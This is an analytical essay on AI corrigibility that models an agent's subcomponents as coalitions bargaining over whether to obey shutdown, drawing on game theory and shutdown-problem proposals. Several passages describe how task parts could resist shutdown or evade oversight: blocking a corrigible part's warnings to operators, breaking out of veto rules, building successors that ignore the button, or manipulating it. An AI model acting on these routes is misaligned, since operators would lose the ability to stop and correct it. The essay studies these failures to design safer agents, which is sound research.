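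To find the ruling coalition R(N) of a group N, we start with single players and work upwards. A single player is always self-enforcing. For a larger group,

When the parts in a group N cannot enforce agreements with each other, a smaller coalition S within N can take control if it has more than half of N's power and would not then shrink further, so that R(S) = S. The coalition that ends up in control, R(N), is the least powerful of these coalitions, or N itself if there are none.

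If no smaller coalition qualifies, the whole group stays together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this rule gives a single coalition except when some powers or sums of powers are equal. They also show that players who look ahead would reach the same coalition by making and voting on proposals.

### When distrust protects C

Suppose part A has power 5, B has 4 and C has 3. Together, A and B have 9 of the 12 units and could expel C. But A would then have 5 of the remaining 9 and could expel B. B foresees this and refuses to join A against C. The same reasoning rules out the other two pairs, because the stronger partner could then expel the weaker one. No part has a majority alone, so all three stay.

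With binding agreements, the majority game had an empty core, because whatever the division, some two parts could both do better by making their own deal. Without binding agreements, B cannot trust A to keep a deal that leaves out C, so a deal between two parts is no longer attractive and the coalition of all three becomes stable.

For this, C only needs more power than the difference between A's and B's. If A had 50, B had 48 and C had 3, all three would stay. But if A and B had 49 each and C had 2, neither A nor B could expel the other, so they could trust each other and would expel C.

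Now suppose the agent has a fourth part, D, with power 6. The total is 18, so a coalition needs more than 9 to take over. D could win with A or with B, but it would then expel its partner, so neither accepts. Any three parts would form a self-enforcing majority. A, B and C have the least combined power, 12, so they rule and expel D, the strongest part.

C could be the strongest part. If three task parts have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the outcome depends on C's power as follows, leaving aside exact ties:

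| C's power | Who rules |
|---|---|
| below 1 | the three task parts |
| between 1 and 5 | C and the two weaker task parts |
| between 5 and 12 | the three task parts |
| above 12 | C alone |

If training raised C's power from 4.5 to 6, C would lose its place and would not regain it until it was stronger than all the task parts combined. If C's power is below 1, C is too weak to be useful, because any group of three that includes it has one member stronger than the other two combined.

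Adding or removing a single member always destabilises a self-enforcing coalition under majority rule. When the parts have nearly equal power, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. Seven such parts would stay together, because three of them are not a majority and any group of four, five or six would itself break up. If engineers added an eighth part, the seven weakest would expel the strongest.

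Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this fragility with Stalin's Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 people appointed to it between 1919 and 1952, 12 survived through 1952, and the Politburo ordered 17 of the deaths. In a simplified version, five members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, and the whole group is self-enforcing. If any of the four weaker members dies, the strongest has a majority and rules alone. If the strongest dies, the three weakest expel the member with power 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compare that member to Lavrentiy Beria, whose colleagues overthrew him four months after Stalin's death and had him executed.

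Removing a badly behaved task part could be dangerous if C were the part with power 5 in such an agent. Deleting the part with power 3 would leave the strongest task part with 20 of the remaining 39 units of power, enough to expel C.

A higher threshold for expulsion might seem to make C safer, but this is not always true. With powers of 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, the results are erratic:

| Share of power needed to expel the rest | Who rules |
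|---|---|
| more than 50% | A, B and C |
| more than 58% | B and C |
| more than 60% | A and B |
| more than 65% | A and C |
| more than 70% | A and B |
| more than 80% | A, B and C |

With a 60% threshold, A and B can still expel C, since they have 75% of the power. Afterwards A has only 56% of the remaining power, too little to expel B. The higher threshold protects B from A, so B no longer has a reason to protect C.

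### How commitment and foresight change the result

A 2009 extension of the model, with no limit on the number of rounds, compares groups that can make commitments with groups that cannot. The minimum winning coalition forms when groups can make commitments, as Riker expected, but the ruling coalition is always larger than the minimum when they cannot.

A larger coalition does not necessarily include C. If the parts have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the minimum winning coalition is the parts with powers 4 and 6. Without commitment, the parts with powers 3, 4 and 5 rule. Lack of commitment would therefore help C if its power were 3 or 5 and hurt it if its power were 6.

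Ngo hopes that agents will keep their past promises because breaking them would invite their future selves to do the same. This habit would help C hold A and B to a promise to obey shutdown commands, but it would also let A promise never to expel B. If A and B agreed to that first, C might never be in a position to ask for the promise about shutdown.

The comparison between groups with and without commitment reverses when players care little about the future. In the example with powers of 5, 4 and 3, B gets a third of the prize if all three parts stay. If B helps A expel C, B gets four-ninths until A expels it too, and then nothing. Suppose the parts divide a new prize in every round and A would expel B after one round. B would then protect C only if it valued each round at more than a quarter of the one before. If A needed ten rounds to expel B, the threshold would rise from a quarter to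 about 87%.

C is therefore most exposed when B has little to lose later. If a session will end before A can expel B, B can take the larger share without risk.

### Do people look far enough ahead?

The dissertation *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) includes a laboratory experiment that tested the theory on a simplified version of the game. Students at the University of Hawaii played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, usually for a prize of $5. In theory, all three players should stay together every time.

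They did so in only about 30% of the early games and 40% of the later ones. In the first few games, more than half of the groups ended with one player taking everything. Players with power 35 offered a partnership to the weakest player 73% of the time, and the weakest accepted about half of the two-player offers it received. When the weakest player proposed a partnership with the player who had power 35 and the proposal passed, the stronger partner ended up alone 79% of the time.

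Exploiting short-sighted partners was profitable. A player with power 35 could expect to earn $2.84 by offering the weakest player a partnership, compared with $1.75 if all three stayed together. The players learned from experience, and the share whose choices best fitted the theory rose from 41% in early games to 55% in later ones. A final prize of $50 may also have made them more careful, but there were too few sessions to be sure.

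If C were the weakest part, it would probably get the most tempting offers. It would have to refuse to join one task part against the other, even when joining would give it a larger share at first. C could do this by following a fixed rule, without looking ahead. But C's refusal would not be enough if B also failed to look ahead and joined A.

In *Too Big to Prevail* (2021), Ke, Morath and colleagues studied a similar problem with 240 participants at Wuhan University. In each group of four, three weak players had 4 votes each and a strong player had 7 or 9. The strong player and any one weak player could form a majority, and so could the three weak players together. In some groups, players made a single binding agreement on both the coalition and how to split the prize. In others, they formed a coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, and a split needed more than two-thirds of the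 coalition's votes.

The extra two votes matter only when the split comes after the coalition forms. In a coalition with one weak player, a strong player with 7 votes has 64% of the coalition's votes and needs its partner's consent. With 9 votes, it has 69% and can take everything. As Ke and colleagues predicted, the increase from 7 to 9 did not significantly change the strong player's chance of winning when the split was binding. When the split came later, the player with 9 votes was less likely to be in the winning coalition and earned less on average. Letting players announce beforehand how they intended to divide the prize did not solve the problem.

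This experiment supports the prediction that weaker players avoid a partner they cannot restrain. This avoidance helps C if a task part is the strongest, and hurts C if C itself is the strongest.

### Would the same distrust exist between an agent's parts?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that A gains by expelling B. In the running game, A has no reason to expel B once C has gone, because A and B together earn 80 and no part can earn anything alone. B can therefore join A safely, and C loses the protection it had when the prize was fixed.

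The lack of binding agreements might even harm C in this game. With powers of 5, 4 and 3 and a proportional split, the parts would receive:

| Ruling coalition | Total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 25 |
| A and B | 80 | 44.4 | 35.6 | 0 |

A and B both gain by expelling C, because C's fixed share of 25 is more than the 20 it adds to the total. Under binding agreements, C could offer to accept a share of 10, and all three would be better off than if A and B worked alone. Without such agreements, C cannot make that offer. Distrust between A and B therefore protects C only if they are rivals, and C needs some other protection if the task parts depend on each other.

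The model also leaves out disagreement about policy. Players care only about whether they belong to the ruling coalition and how large their share is, but B might care more about avoiding shutdown than about having a share of control. Suppose B would get 40 units in a coalition of all three but lose 10 of them to interruptions, leaving 30. If A ruled alone, its software work might still produce data worth 35 to B. B would then help A expel C, even if it knew that A would expel it next.

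Fixed power is another doubtful assumption, because training can strengthen some parts and weaken others. If A's power rose from 5 to 8 while B and C stayed at 4 and 3, A would have a majority on its own. Nothing would change if all three grew in proportion. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) studied models in which winning makes players more powerful and losers can take part in later rounds. In a dissertation, Jandoc finds that when winners accumulate power, self-enforcement can conflict with the rationality axiom unless the model restricts how much power players have or which coalitions they can form.

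Acemoglu and colleagues rule out the return of expelled players to keep the analysis tractable. This assumption might be wrong for a neural network, where a suppressed part could still exist and become active again. If B could return and join C against A, A would gain less by expelling B.

The results also depend on the assumption that the winners share the prize in proportion to their power. *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* reports an experiment in which payoffs were close to proportional when bargainers could commit to a majority coalition before committing to a split. Otherwise, payoffs depended on whose votes the coalition needed. The parts in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues cannot commit to a coalition, so they might not share in proportion to power.

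If the winners shared equally instead, the stronger member of any pair would still gain by taking everything, so all three parts would still stay together when their powers were 5, 4 and 3. But in the agent with four parts, the parts would have no reason to prefer the group with the least power, so the strongest part would not necessarily be left out. The prediction that distrust can protect a weak C therefore depends less on how the winners share than the prediction that a strong C will be left out.

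Finally, A and B might learn to trust each other without enforcement. In laboratory experiments, people who bargain repeatedly sometimes keep the same partners and the same split over many rounds. If A and B worked together for long enough, each might gain more by keeping the partnership than by betraying it.

### What a breakaway is worth

The core still matters when agreements are not binding. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that the self-enforcing ruling coalitions match the core of a related game without transferable utility. The value of leaving a coalition depends on what happens afterward, so a coalition can be self-enforcing if every group that could break away from it would break up in turn.

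Stability also depends on how the remaining players respond when a coalition leaves. The characteristic function hides this dependence because it gives each coalition a single value. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) studies systems of artificial agents in which one group's success can depend on what the others do. It points out that game theory has no generally accepted definition of the core for such games.

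The most pessimistic definition is the alpha-core. An outcome is in the alpha-core if no coalition can break away with a plan that makes all of its members better off whatever the outsiders do. Gutierrez and colleagues also describe two less common alternatives. In the beta-core, the outsiders choose the most damaging response and the coalition then adapts to it as well as it can. In the gamma-core, the outsiders split up and each does what is best for itself.

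In the earlier example with oversight, the three parts earn 95 if they accept shutdown commands, and A and B earn 100 if they break away undetected. Suppose now that the operators can learn of a breakaway only from C, and that A and B lose everything if the operators act on a report. The value of breaking away then depends on C:

| C's response | What A and B expect | C's largest stable share |
|---|---|---|
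| C reports, and the operators always act | 0 | 95 |
| C reports, and the operators act half the time | 50 | 45 |
| C stays silent | 100 | no stable division |

The alpha-core assumes the most damaging response that C can make. If C has a working channel to the operators, A and B must plan for a report from C. If A and B can block the channel, the last row applies even under the most pessimistic definition.

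Gutierrez and colleagues object that worst-case reasoning counts responses that rational outsiders would never choose, so they also define a version that considers only credible responses, which leave the outsiders no worse off than before the breakaway. C's report would probably be credible, because C wants the operators to be able to stop the agent. A's threat to ruin the shared work probably would not be, because carrying it out would also hurt A.

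The first row of the table also shows a weakness of the alpha-core. It allows C to demand nearly everything in return for staying in the coalition, because A and B fear the worst outcome if they break away. If C always reported disobedience, it could discourage a breakaway without using the threat of reporting to demand compute.

Assumptions about outsiders can also determine whether any stable outcome exists. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied compromises between agents that cannot communicate or enforce agreements. In one example, two players have goals of their own but can also pursue a goal that they share. The third player benefits when they pursue their separate goals. If A and B are the first two players and C is the third, the main outcomes are:

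| What the parts do | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A and B pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| A and B adopt a compromise that also helps C | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The compromise is better for everyone than pursuing separate goals, but A and B can get 8 each by leaving C out. If C assumes that A and B would return to their separate goals if it refused a deal, it expects to get 15 on its own. A stable outcome would then have to give 8 to A, 8 to B and at least 15 to C, which is impossible. If C recognises that A and B might work together against it, it can count on only 5, and the second outcome is stable.

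Treutlein proves that the alpha-core is never empty when each player's payoff is the sum of what every player contributes to it, as it is in this example. The result also holds for a stricter version in which outsiders can form their own coalitions but cannot make threats. But the result guarantees only that some stable outcome exists, and C may do badly in it.

A fair compromise may also fail. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, every player gets 3 without a deal, and this solution gives the first two players 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The first two give up little by helping the third, but it can do little for them in return. They can guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating only with each other. A corrigible part that needs a lot from the task parts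 and does little for their goals would be in the third player's position.

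## Which decision rules keep the corrigible part in every winning coalition?

When any two of the three parts can take control, A and B can agree to leave C out. The obvious remedy is to require C's agreement, which would make C a veto player, meaning a member of every winning coalition. In a simple game, vetoes also determine whether the parts can divide a prize stably.

### What a veto does to the division

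When the winners of a simple game divide a fixed prize, the core is empty if no player has a veto. If some players do, the core contains exactly the divisions that give those players the whole prize. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) state this result as folklore in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*.

Suppose the prize is 100 and B has no veto. Then some coalition wins without B. Adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so the coalition of everyone except B also wins. That coalition could take the whole 100, so a stable division must give it 100, which leaves nothing for B. The same argument applies to every part without a veto. If no part has a veto, a stable division would give every part nothing, but the shares must add up to 100, so no stable division exists.

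If some parts do have a veto and they divide the whole prize among themselves, in any proportions, no group can gain by leaving. Every winning coalition contains all the veto parts, so its members already receive the full 100, and a losing coalition would get nothing on its own.

| Weights of A, B and C | Quota | Who has a veto | Stable divisions of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 5 | nobody | none |
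| 1, 1, 2 | 3 | C | C gets 100 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 4 | A and C | any split between A and C |
| 4, 3, 2 | 8 | all three | any division |

In the second row, C can win with either A or B but not alone, and A and B cannot win without C. If A asked for a share, C could turn to B. In the last row, every part has a veto, so C is guaranteed a place in the winning coalition, but every division is stable, including 50 for A, 50 for B and nothing for C.

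The theorem applies only to a fixed prize. In the running game, the three parts earn 100 together, and C earns 50 with either partner. Giving C a veto would reduce what A and B can earn together without C from 80 to 0. C's largest stable share would rise from 20 to 100, and its Shapley value from 23.3 to 50, but its smallest stable share would still be 0.

For a corrigible part C, the scope of its veto matters more than its share. C needs a veto over the agent continuing after a shutdown command, not over it stopping.

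### A task part and a shutdown part

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell describe an agent with two parts, one maximising a task utility u₁ and the other a shutdown utility u₂. They use the two-step problem of Soares and colleagues, in which a button may be pressed between the agent's two actions. Each part has a veto, so both must agree on an action at each step. If either refuses, the agent takes a fixed default action.

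The parts also plan on different assumptions about the button:

- The task part maximises E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown part maximises E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

The do() notation, from the study of causation, means fixing the button's state and cutting its links to everything that would normally affect it. The task part plans as if the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does, and the shutdown part plans as if a press is certain.

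Wentworth and Lorell expect three results. The first is a bet in which the task part gives up all influence over the second step if the button is pressed, in return for full control if it isn't, and the shutdown part accepts the opposite terms. Both agree because each plans as if it has given away nothing. Once the state of the button is known, the part the operators chose has complete control.

The second result is that whatever the agent does at the first step must be at least as good as the default for both parts. The shutdown part would presumably veto any attempt by the task part to build a successor that pursued only the task, since that successor would resist being stopped later. This addresses the requirement about successors, which the correction term of Soares and colleagues failed to meet.

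The third result is that the agent will not try to influence the button, because both parts plan as if nothing could influence it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this result. They worry that bets with outside agents who predict the button normally might restore the incentive to influence it.

An exchange in the comments shows why the do() operation matters. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. In the first, someone presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both are worth 0 to the task part and to the shutdown part. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, along with something worth 6 to the task part and −6 to the shutdown part.

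If each part averaged only over the scenarios that matched its assumption, both would want the agent to leave the button unpressed in the third scenario. Moving that scenario from the pressed cases to the unpressed cases would raise the task part's average from 0 to 3 and the shutdown part's from −3 to 0, so the parts would agree to manipulate the button. With do(), both parts treat the button as already set in all three scenarios. Their averages are then 2 and −2 whatever the agent plans to do with the button, so neither part gains from manipulating it. The commenter who raised the problem accepted this answer.

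Wentworth and Lorell would allow for a button press at any time by adding a part for each moment at which the first press could come, plus one for no press. Ten possible moments would require eleven parts, each with a veto. One commenter objected that extending the method to many kinds of instruction would require so many parts that at least one would almost certainly veto any given plan. If a hundred parts each vetoed 1% of plans independently, they would block 63% of plans. Another commenter replied that parts for neighbouring moments would be nearly identical, so their vetoes should mostly coincide. This reply addresses the timing of a single button, but not a long list of unrelated instructions.

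### Where the two vetoes fall short

One problem Wentworth and Lorell admit is that the vetoes leave bargaining power undetermined, and the veto theorem helps to explain why. With two veto players, every division of a fixed prize is stable, so the rule allows both an agent that works almost all the time and one that hardly works. Wentworth and Lorell would like the task part to have most of the power, but they do not specify a mechanism for this, and *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* rejects the most obvious candidate.

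The default action, which the agent takes if its parts don't agree, also matters. The safest default is to do nothing, but a shutdown part may prefer that to anything the task part can offer, in which case it would veto every plan. The theorem assumes that a player who blocks an agreement gets nothing, whereas this part would get its favourite outcome. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that the default is not the best case for either part, which leaves the designer to find a shutdown utility that makes this true.

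A commenter suggested giving the shutdown part something to bargain for by adding a second do-nothing action that gives it a bonus of 1. If each period of work left the shutdown part 0.1 worse off than the default, it would accept a plan that took the bonus in one period out of eleven and worked in the other ten. But the designer would have to keep the bonus and the loss from working in the right proportion, which resembles the original difficulty of setting the reward for shutdown. Another commenter thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the shutdown problem.

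The shutdown part also would not veto removing the button, because it plans as if someone will press it anyway. The hope is that the task part, which plans as if nobody will press it, won't bother to remove it. Both parts want an accurate reading of the button, but neither has a reason to let humans reach it. One commenter imagined the button in a vault full of sensors, with no people inside. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent would not try to keep the button working or to avoid killing its operators as a side effect. So their shutdown part differs from C, whose goal depends on what the operators actually tell the agent to do.

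Another objection is that the shutdown part could hinder the agent's work. Suppose an investment loses 1 now and earns 10 in every later period. The shutdown part expects the agent to stop before the first gain, so it might count only the loss and veto the plan. One reply is that these figures are the task part's utilities, and the shutdown part's could be entirely different. That is correct, but then the shutdown part's utility function, u₂, must be designed so that the part doesn't veto such plans.

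The agent might also lose money by betting as if the button were unrelated to the person pressing it. The suggested fix was to add a third part that has ordinary beliefs and cares only about profiting from the bets inside the agent. Nobody had a good argument about whether this part would restore the incentive to influence the button.

### Threats, removal and escape

One commenter pointed out that if each of n parts has a veto, any of them could demand 1/n of the benefits and threaten to veto everything until it got that share. The designer's wish to give one part more power would then have little effect.

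Such threats are more believable from a part that loses little by carrying them out. The shutdown part is in that position if doing nothing suits it, while the task part would lose everything it wants. This asymmetry favours the shutdown part, which makes the agent less likely to disobey but also less useful.

The commenter considered three remedies and found problems with each. Bargaining power could depend on how much compute each part has, though this would make the outcome more chaotic. Some parts' vetoes could work only some of the time, but this would probably undermine the guarantees and leave the threats in place. Or the designer could give the parts expectations about one another that make threats look unprofitable, but those expectations would sometimes be false and could distort how the agent deals with the rest of the world.

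Another objection was that each part would have a reason to destroy the other before the button was pressed, to get rid of its veto. The rules should prevent this, since destroying a part is an action which that part could veto. The danger arises if a part can act without going through the vote. Wentworth and Lorell list this "subagent break out" among the problems they have not solved. They assume that the parts negotiate through the proper channel and can make binding contracts, an assumption that Acemoglu and colleagues dropped.

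The same commenter doubted that the balance would survive if one part became much smarter than the other. Ngo is more hopeful, and writes in *Coalitional agency* that a "dumb" part can keep significant influence among highly intelligent ones because it secured that influence earlier. Ngo compares this to the effect of childhood goals on an adult. A veto written into the agent's code early on would protect the less intelligent part more strongly, but only as long as the smarter part could not rewrite the code.

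Both parts may also agree to copy the agent to other machines, since each expects to control the copies. One commenter feared that the parts would leave out the equipment that carries the button's signal. The reply was that copying is harmless if the copies respect the signal, and that both parts would want the signal to be accurate, because each plans as if the button's true state will favour that part.

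### Ranking goals instead of letting them bargain

Threats matter only if the parts can negotiate. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the goals separate but gives them no chance to bargain. A single planner maximises a weighted sum of five utility functions, which Nayebi calls heads:

1. Deference: +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
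2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. Task: ordinary usefulness, limited to between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list, and three of the gaps must be large enough:

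- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅, where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty that must outweigh the task

Suppose B is 10 and c is 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which subtracts 2 × 73 = 146 from the weighted total. The agent could gain at most 84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task, for a total of 145. Switch access cannot add to the gain, because acting without approval in this game means disabling the switch. The agent therefore waits, however attractive the task is.

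The limit on the task head is essential because if the task could be worth up to 100 instead of 10, the possible gain would be 325 and the agent would act without approval.

Votes can illustrate the ranking, although Nayebi does not use them. If the five heads have 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is 16, the four heads below deference have only 15 votes together, so deference prevails whenever it votes. It belongs to every winning coalition and also wins alone, so it is a dictator as well as a veto player, with a Shapley–Shubik index of 1. If it is indifferent and abstains, the quota falls to 8 and switch access decides in the same way. The task head decides only when the four heads above it have no preference.

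The numbers of votes are not suitable as weights. Even with B and c both equal to 1, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would narrowly fail the third condition, which requires α₄ to be more than twice α₅. A head's influence on the sum also depends on how much its score can change, whereas a vote is fixed.

Unlike mutual vetoes, the ranking avoids extortion, because the task head can neither threaten the deference head nor offer it anything. The agent also does not sit idle by default, because waiting for approval scores better than switching itself off. However, the agent asks before every action for which approval is available, and nothing inside it can overrule the deference head if that head misreads an instruction.

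Nayebi proves that an agent with these weights is exactly corrigible over a single round. If the heads or the planning are imperfect, the probability of failure is at most the total error multiplied by a constant that depends on the margins by which the conditions hold. With weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, the margins are so thin that the total error would have to stay below about 0.003 to keep this bound under 1%. Weights of 300, 160, 150, 100 and 1 would raise that error limit to 0.225. But larger weights also magnify errors in the heads they multiply, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by raising them.

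The proof of the guarantee for many rounds covers only agents that care very little about later rounds. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward in one round and γ is how much each round counts compared with the one before. M is more than four times α₄, because the top four weights are all at least α₄, while the margin for the low-impact head is less than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one-ninth. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps as γ approaches 1, but this would not satisfy the condition, because larger weights also increase M.

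Nayebi addresses the removal problem by writing the values into the agent and having every agent it creates inherit them. The low-impact head protects a list of goals, one of which is that the agent's values and weights stay unchanged. This protection weakens as the list grows, because the head averages over the goals. With ten goals, a complete change of values that affected nothing else would lower the head's score by only 0.1, so α₄ would have to be more than 20B times α₅ to prevent it.

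If an attacker overwrites the values anyway, no general method can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this with an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running. A perfect safety test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible to check whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

The 2025 version calls the framework implementable and suggests a signal for each head in a language model. For example, the probability that the model produces a stop token could measure deference. It says the signals for truthfulness and impact work within a chat but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. The 2026 version makes a more cautious claim, that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

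### Paying the parts to stay together

Operators who cannot change the decision rule could change the payoffs. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that makes the core non-empty. The payment goes to the grand coalition as a whole, and only if nobody leaves it.

When the three parts in the running game earn 85 together, they need 90 for a stable division, so the cost of stability is 5. When they divide a prize of 100 by majority, they need 150, so the cost is 50, half the prize. In general, if n equal players vote and s of them are enough to win, the cost is n/s − 1 times the prize:

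| Number of equal parts | Votes needed | Payment as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The cost of stability is 0 under unanimity because every part has a veto. Bachrach and colleagues show that it is at least 1/n of the prize in any weighted voting game without a veto player. With three parts, none of which has a veto, the operators would have to add at least a third of the prize, whatever the weights.

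For weighted voting with large weights, calculating the exact amount is computationally intractable in general, but an efficient method can approximate it as closely as the operators like. The exact amount would be easy to calculate for an agent with a handful of parts.

Paying more than the minimum keeps the coalition together but could harm C. In the running game, a payment of exactly 5 guarantees C a share of 10, but a payment of 15 removes the guarantee. In the majority game, a payment of 50 forces an equal split of 50 each, but if the operators paid 100, A and B could take 100 each and leave C with nothing.

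The operators could instead penalise groups that leave. A penalty of 3⅓ stabilised the running game at 85, but the majority game would need one of 33⅓. If the penalty works, the operators never have to impose it. Both methods require the operators to know whether the coalition is intact, and they can see only whether the agent obeys a command. A and B could keep obeying for the payment after C had lost all its influence, then stop when a command made them give up more than the payment was worth.

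### Deciding by lottery

A lottery gives a minority some power without a veto or a subsidy. Newberry and Ord (2021) devised one in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* for someone unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

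If C had 10% of the weight in the lottery, its choice would win 10% of the time. A and B together would control only 90% of the lottery, so they could no longer take everything. With a fixed prize of 100, every coalition can secure an expected amount equal to its percentage weight, so the core contains only the division that gives each part its own weight, and C gets 10. The veto theorem doesn't apply, because coalitions no longer simply win or lose.

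A shutdown command that the agent obeyed one time in ten would be useless. If the draws were independent and nothing changed between them, the operators would have to press the button 22 times for a 90% chance of stopping the agent. Giving C more weight would help, but even with 90% of the weight, C would lose one draw in ten.

The better argument for the lottery is that it encourages compromise. Suppose ignoring a command is worth 100 to the task parts, A and B, and obeying it immediately is worth 0, while C's values are the reverse. Without a deal, the lottery is worth 90 to A and B and 10 to C. If the agent could instead save its work and stop within a minute, this might be worth 95 to A and B and 90 to C. Everyone would vote for it, and the agent would stop every time. But A and B would reject any compromise worth less than 90 to them, so C gets reliable obedience only when they give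 up less than a tenth of what is at stake, which is when an agent has least reason to resist.

C could do better by trading votes. Newberry and Ord let delegates exchange votes on one question for votes on another, so C could support A and B on how to do their tasks in return for their votes on shutdown. This works best if the parliament settles its shutdown policy together with many other questions. If it takes each question separately, C has nothing to trade when a command arrives, and the agent may make a series of choices that every part likes less than some other series. Settling everything at once avoids both problems, but the decision becomes too complex to work out.

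Another variant is meant to rule out wildly unpopular results. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates never discover this, but they acknowledge that real ones would. An agent's parts might discover it too if they learned from experience. Once A and B noticed that C never won a draw, they would have no reason to compromise.

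If the parts only had to divide compute, they could do so without drawing lots. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar approach to charity, in which donors split their money among causes in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend them. C could have a tenth of the agent's compute in every period, but a shutdown can't be divided this way.

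### Backing from outside the agent

C may also gain leverage because it can warn people outside the agent. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives this as an example of how control methods may change the bargaining among an AI's parts even if the AI could defeat those methods.

The running game shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the three parts earn 85 together, and A and B can earn 80 without C but lose everything if C's warning leads the operators to catch them. A 12.5% chance of being caught reduces their expected earnings to 70. The coalition of all three is then just stable, with 35 each for A and B and 15 for C. A fairly small chance of detection therefore stabilises the coalition as well as the outside payment of 5 does, and C gets 15 rather than the 10 it would get with the payment.

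Warnings are much less effective when the parts divide a fixed prize by majority. A and B expect less if they leave C out, but C can still win the full 100 with either of them. Unless A and B are certain to be caught, no division gives every pair as much as it could expect to win by itself, so the core is empty. Once they are certain to be caught, they can gain nothing without C, and C effectively has a veto.

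The operators may have to respond to occasional tests so that A and B stay convinced that a warning would work. They also have to tell honest warnings from false ones. If C exaggerated to gain compute, the operators might start ignoring its warnings, and A and B could then exclude it from the coalition without risking intervention.

### What each rule costs

The rules differ most when A and B hold 90% of the weight and want to ignore a shutdown command:

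| Rule | Does the agent stop? | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C can block continuing | yes, if C insists | C can hold up work or demand a large share | A and B cannot act outside the rule |
| Every part can block continuing | yes, if any part insists | any part can hold up work | the default action is safe, but C does not prefer it to everything else |
| Ranked heads | yes | the agent waits for approval | the heads are accurate and the task reward is limited |
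| Outside payment | only if the payment exceeds what A and B gain by continuing | 5 on top of 85, or half of a fixed prize | the operators can tell whether C still has influence |
| Lottery | one time in ten, unless the parts compromise | C's choice sometimes wins with little support | nobody can ignore or rig the draw |
| Backing from outside | only if A and B fear being caught | continuous oversight | A and B cannot block C's warnings |

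Only the first three rules put C, or the deference head in its place, in every winning coalition. The others penalize leaving C out or make it riskier, so they fail when continuing is valuable enough. They may still be worth having, because A and B might find a way around a veto, and a warning from C would then be useful.

It is harder to decide which actions the veto should cover. If it applied only after a shutdown command, C could hold up little ordinary work. This would fit Ngo's suggestion in *Coalitional agency* that parts should have clearly separated responsibilities, since an agent may become steadily less functional if many parts weigh in on every decision. But before any command arrived, A and B could build a successor that ignored the button or weaken the circuit that gave C its veto. To prevent this, C would need a say over earlier actions too, as the shutdown part has in Wentworth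 and Lorell's design. The more of those actions the veto covered, the more work C could block as leverage to get other things it wanted.

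## Does an agent accept shutdown if the corrigible part is in its coalition?

A veto can guarantee C, the corrigible part, a place in every winning coalition, but it does not determine what that coalition does. C might accept a bargain in which the agent always stops when someone presses the button, but the agent could still have a reason to make a press less likely or more likely, which would violate the second or third requirement on the 2015 list.

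### A bargain that obeys the button but interferes with it

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 post by A.H., examines this possibility for an agent with two parts in the two-step problem of Soares and colleagues. The task part's utility depends only on the agent's actions. The shutdown part's utility is c_H if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down, c_L if someone presses it and the agent carries on, and c_M if nobody presses it. A.H. represents the bargain between the parts as a single agent that maximises the expected product of their utilities.

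Getting the agent to obey is easy. If both utilities run from 0 to 1 and c_L is 0, ignoring a press of the shutdown button makes the product 0, no matter how much the task part gains. Shutting down is better as long as it leaves the task part with a utility above 0.

Suppose the task part gets 1 if the agent finishes its work and 0.8 if it stops on command, because most of the work survives. The shutdown part gets 1 if the agent stops on command and 0.4 if nobody presses the button. The agent's value is then 0.8 after a press and 0.4 without one. If the chance of a press is 0.1, the expected value is 0.44.

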